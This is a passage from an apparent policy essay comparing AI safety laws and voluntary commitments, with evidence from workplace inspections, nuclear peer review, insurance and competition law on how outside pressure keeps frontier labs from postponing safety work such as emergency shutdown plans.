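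Under SB 53, the developer still writes the plan. If it never promises to upgrade its security before the next model, the state has little to enforce. The developer can also change the plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A lab that wanted to withdraw a difficult promise, as Anthropic did in February 2026, could do so legally, but it would have to explain the change in public, which makes quiet neglect harder.

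The EU code requires signatories to create, implement and update a framework, decide what level of risk is acceptable, and use that judgement when deciding whether to continue developing, selling or using a model. This is closer to a duty to achieve safety than a duty to describe it. Each company proposes its own criteria, but a regulator can challenge them because following the code doesn't conclusively prove that a company is obeying the Act. CSET considers the code's safety chapter far more demanding than the industry's usual practice.

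The accord's signatories also promise to fix the problems their teams and auditors find, but no regulator can make them do it. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the accord allows for its measures to become law later. Voluntary promises can also expire. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, recounts how leading AI companies signed a pledge at the 2024 Munich Security Conference to limit the risks to elections. The pledge expired at the end of that year, and the 2025 conference made no effort to replace it.

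### What would change for the emergency plan?

The hypothetical lab's half-finished plan for responding to the theft of a model did not specify who could shut the model down or who would call the government. The table gives a judgement of how much each instrument would help.

| Instrument | What it would add | What leaders could still put off |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Staff and procedures to report the theft within five days | Deciding who may shut the model down |
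| SB 53 | A published account of how the lab responds to critical incidents, which it must follow | The details, because the lab writes the account |
| RAISE Act | A shorter deadline for reporting | Much the same as under SB 53 |
| White House Accord | Auditors and a board committee who might find the gaps | All of it, with no legal penalty |
| Paris Call | A promise to be able to shut down models, including in training and internal use | All of it, because there is no deadline |

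The Paris Call comes closest to addressing the main gap, but it is among the weakest of the five measures in force. The laws mostly help with reporting incidents to the authorities. Even there, SB 53 counts the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A lab could have a dangerous model stolen and have no duty under that provision to tell California until someone was hurt as a result.

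The laws could still speed up the plan by removing some of the eight points where it might fail. With an 80 percent chance of passing each point, the plan needed about six monthly attempts on average. Suppose a legal duty guaranteed that the gap was reported, reached the agenda, had an owner and got a follow-up. The plan would then have a 41 percent chance of passing the other four points each month, so it would need about two and a half attempts.

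None of the five sets a deadline for labs to rehearse a shutdown. A rule requiring a yearly drill with an outside observer would help this plan more than another promise of adequate resources.

### Surprise inspections in California

Workplace inspections provide good evidence on whether outside checks improve safety. California's safety regulator randomly selected some businesses in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that the regulator could have inspected but didn't.

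Injury rates fell 9.4 percent at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell 26 percent. The researchers detected no loss of jobs, sales or firms' chances of survival. The regulator chose which workplaces to inspect at random, so better management at the inspected firms is an unlikely explanation. Firms might have discouraged workers from reporting injuries, but that would probably have hidden minor injuries more than expensive ones, and costs fell more than injury rates did.

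A single visit may improve safety about as much as a one-standard-deviation increase in a firm's cash flow, based on Cohn and Wardlaw's estimate. That is encouraging for AI labs, where more money seems unlikely to improve safety.

Factory inspectors look for known hazards, such as a saw without a guard. An inspector at an AI lab could similarly check whether an emergency plan exists, when staff last practised it and who can copy the model weights. Inspections would probably help most with this kind of work, and much less with alignment research, because its progress is hard to check.

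### Peer review at nuclear plants

After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, US nuclear companies created a private inspector, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Roughly every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other companies. It grades the plant and shares the grade with the heads of the other companies but not with the public, so a chief executive whose plant does badly has to face peers who know it.

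Reactors had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns each in 1980, and by 2010 they typically had none. Over the same period, they went from running at 56 percent of capacity to 91 percent. These gains can't all be credited to INPO, because the government's regulator also tightened its rules after the accident. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram, 2012) also links changes in the electricity market to a 10 percent improvement in how much reactors ran. INPO reviewed every US plant, so there is no group of unreviewed US plants to compare them with.

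Peer reviewers can also miss years of postponed safety work. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the reactor's steel lid. Managers had put off properly cleaning and inspecting the lid, and neither INPO nor the government had made them do it.

Nuclear companies had unusually strong reasons to cooperate. Most were local monopolies when they founded INPO, so they didn't lose customers by helping another company's plant. They also knew that one more accident could close all their plants. AI labs share some of that worry, but they compete for the same customers and researchers, and would be reluctant to let a rival's engineers inspect their work. A lab version of INPO would probably need reviewers who don't work for competitors, and a regulator those reviewers could turn to if a lab ignored them.

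### Can insurance put a price on neglect?

Insurance can reward a lab for safety work every year, even when nothing goes wrong. Suppose a lab is legally liable for the $20 billion of harm that the theft of its model would do to outsiders, and it insures against this. The security upgrade cuts the chance of a theft by 1.5 percentage points, so an insurer that priced the risk correctly could lower the premium by $300 million. The upgrade was already worth $60 million to the lab, so its total value would be $360 million, compared with the $100 million cost of doing it on time.

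In this example, insurance changes the lab's decision only if the cover exceeds about $2.7 billion. If the policy and the lab's liability stop at $1 billion, the discount is only $15 million, and the lab still postpones the upgrade.

Insurance can also make neglect worse. If the lab insures its own $4 billion loss from a theft at a price that doesn't depend on its security, it no longer gains from the upgrade. This is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm overall only if insurers do enough to counteract moral hazard, such as by inspecting the company, adjusting its premium to its risk or refusing cover until it meets a standard. For example, an insurer could refuse to cover a lab that had never practised its emergency plan.

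Insurers don't always do this. Trout notes that critics have found insurers charging too little to win customers, and even encouraging them to comply only superficially or hide information. He therefore favours a narrow legal requirement for labs to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a mutual, an insurer owned by the companies it covers. Each lab would then help pay for the other labs' disasters, which would give it a reason to check on those labs. He would not let a lab meet the requirement through an insurer it alone owns, because the lab would then be insuring itself. The nuclear industry has a mutual, which considers INPO's grades when setting premiums.

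The main difficulty is pricing, because an AI insurer has no past catastrophes to study, whereas a car insurer has millions of accidents. The AI insurer could be wrong about the 1.5 points by a factor of ten in either direction. Even without knowing the exact risk, it can still charge more for an obvious weakness, such as having nobody on call who has the authority to stop a model.

Insurance also depends on liability, because a lab doesn't need cover for harm it will never have to pay for. Kraus notes that the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability in the first half of 2025. The signatories of the Paris Call recognise that laws need to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, but they haven't written those laws.

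### Joint research and competition law

Labs have little commercial reason to pay for safety research that also protects their rivals. If three labs would each gain $40 million from a study that costs $90 million, none of them will do it alone, but each would come out $10 million ahead by paying a third. A joint project is also harder to postpone quietly, because a lab that withdraws its engineers for a launch has to tell its partners.

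Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, describes several ways labs can cooperate. They can test each other's models, share reports of accidents and near misses, pool compute for safety work, or agree to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold. Some of this already happens. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in a 2025 pilot. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, runs an information-sharing arrangement and a fund for safety research.

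US competition law makes some of these arrangements risky. Courts are suspicious when competitors agree to limit what they sell, divide up a market or exchange commercially sensitive information. A shared test for dangerous biology skills is fairly easy to defend, but an agreement to hold back new models looks like a limit on output, whatever the reason for it. In 2024, two US agencies withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors. Anthropic asked for clearer guidance the same year. Felstead argues that even an unfounded fear of a lawsuit can stop labs from cooperating.

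He suggests new guidance from regulators, or a law modelled on existing protections for joint research and information sharing. Lawmakers would have to write the exemption carefully, because companies could present an agreement to keep prices high as a safety measure. Lawmakers could require labs to register each project and let officials attend the meetings.

Sharing safety research wouldn't end the race. In Gan's model, labs slow to the coordinated pace if they publish all their capability findings at once, because then no lab can get ahead. But publishing everything would help foreign rivals, and a lab is unlikely to give away the findings its share price depends on.

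### When compliance crowds out the work

Reports to regulators have deadlines, so they can delay the non-urgent work they are supposed to protect. Writing an excellent report on emergency planning, for example, could delay the emergency plan itself. In the earlier queueing example, an executive with an 80 percent load of urgent tasks took about 33 days on average to finish a non-urgent one. If legal reports raise that load to 85 percent, the average doubles to about 67 days.

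Separate compliance staff can write most reports, but only leaders can settle some of the questions the reports raise. Regulators can reduce the reporting burden by accepting each other's documents. The EU code already lets signatories refer to information they have given the AI Office elsewhere instead of repeating it. Regulators can also set deadlines for the safety work itself, rather than for reports about it. A requirement to hold a shutdown drill by June would also take an executive's time, but it would make the lab practice a shutdown.

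Rules may also fall behind the technology. SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations could miss a dangerous model that needs less computing power to train, and a test written into law this year may be useless next year. Rost hypothesizes that disclosure also becomes less useful as models become more capable. He suggests that a court can end the secrecy of a simple sentencing program by making its owner reveal how it works, but that an inspector with full access to a frontier model's weights still wouldn't know what the model will do.

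This is a good argument against writing detailed technical tests into law, but a weaker one against rules about staff, audits and drills. For example, a rule on who may shut down a model at the weekend would need little change for next year's model. Regulators can also approve some changes in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration has a procedure for doing this with AI medical devices that change after they go on sale.

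A harder objection to answer is that even if the accord's audits lower the danger, they don't stop companies from racing, as Gan found. The EU code comes closest to limiting speed, because it may require a company to stop developing a model if the company finds the risk unacceptable. But each company judges its own models, and its rivals may reach a different conclusion about theirs.

Rules that don't limit how fast labs develop models can still protect safety and governance work that barely slows them down. A lab can write an emergency plan, hire an auditor and practise a shutdown without falling far behind, and rivals under the same law must do the same. Such rules are much less likely to protect a safeguard that would delay the next model by six months, because a lab under pressure will look for the quickest version that satisfies the regulator.
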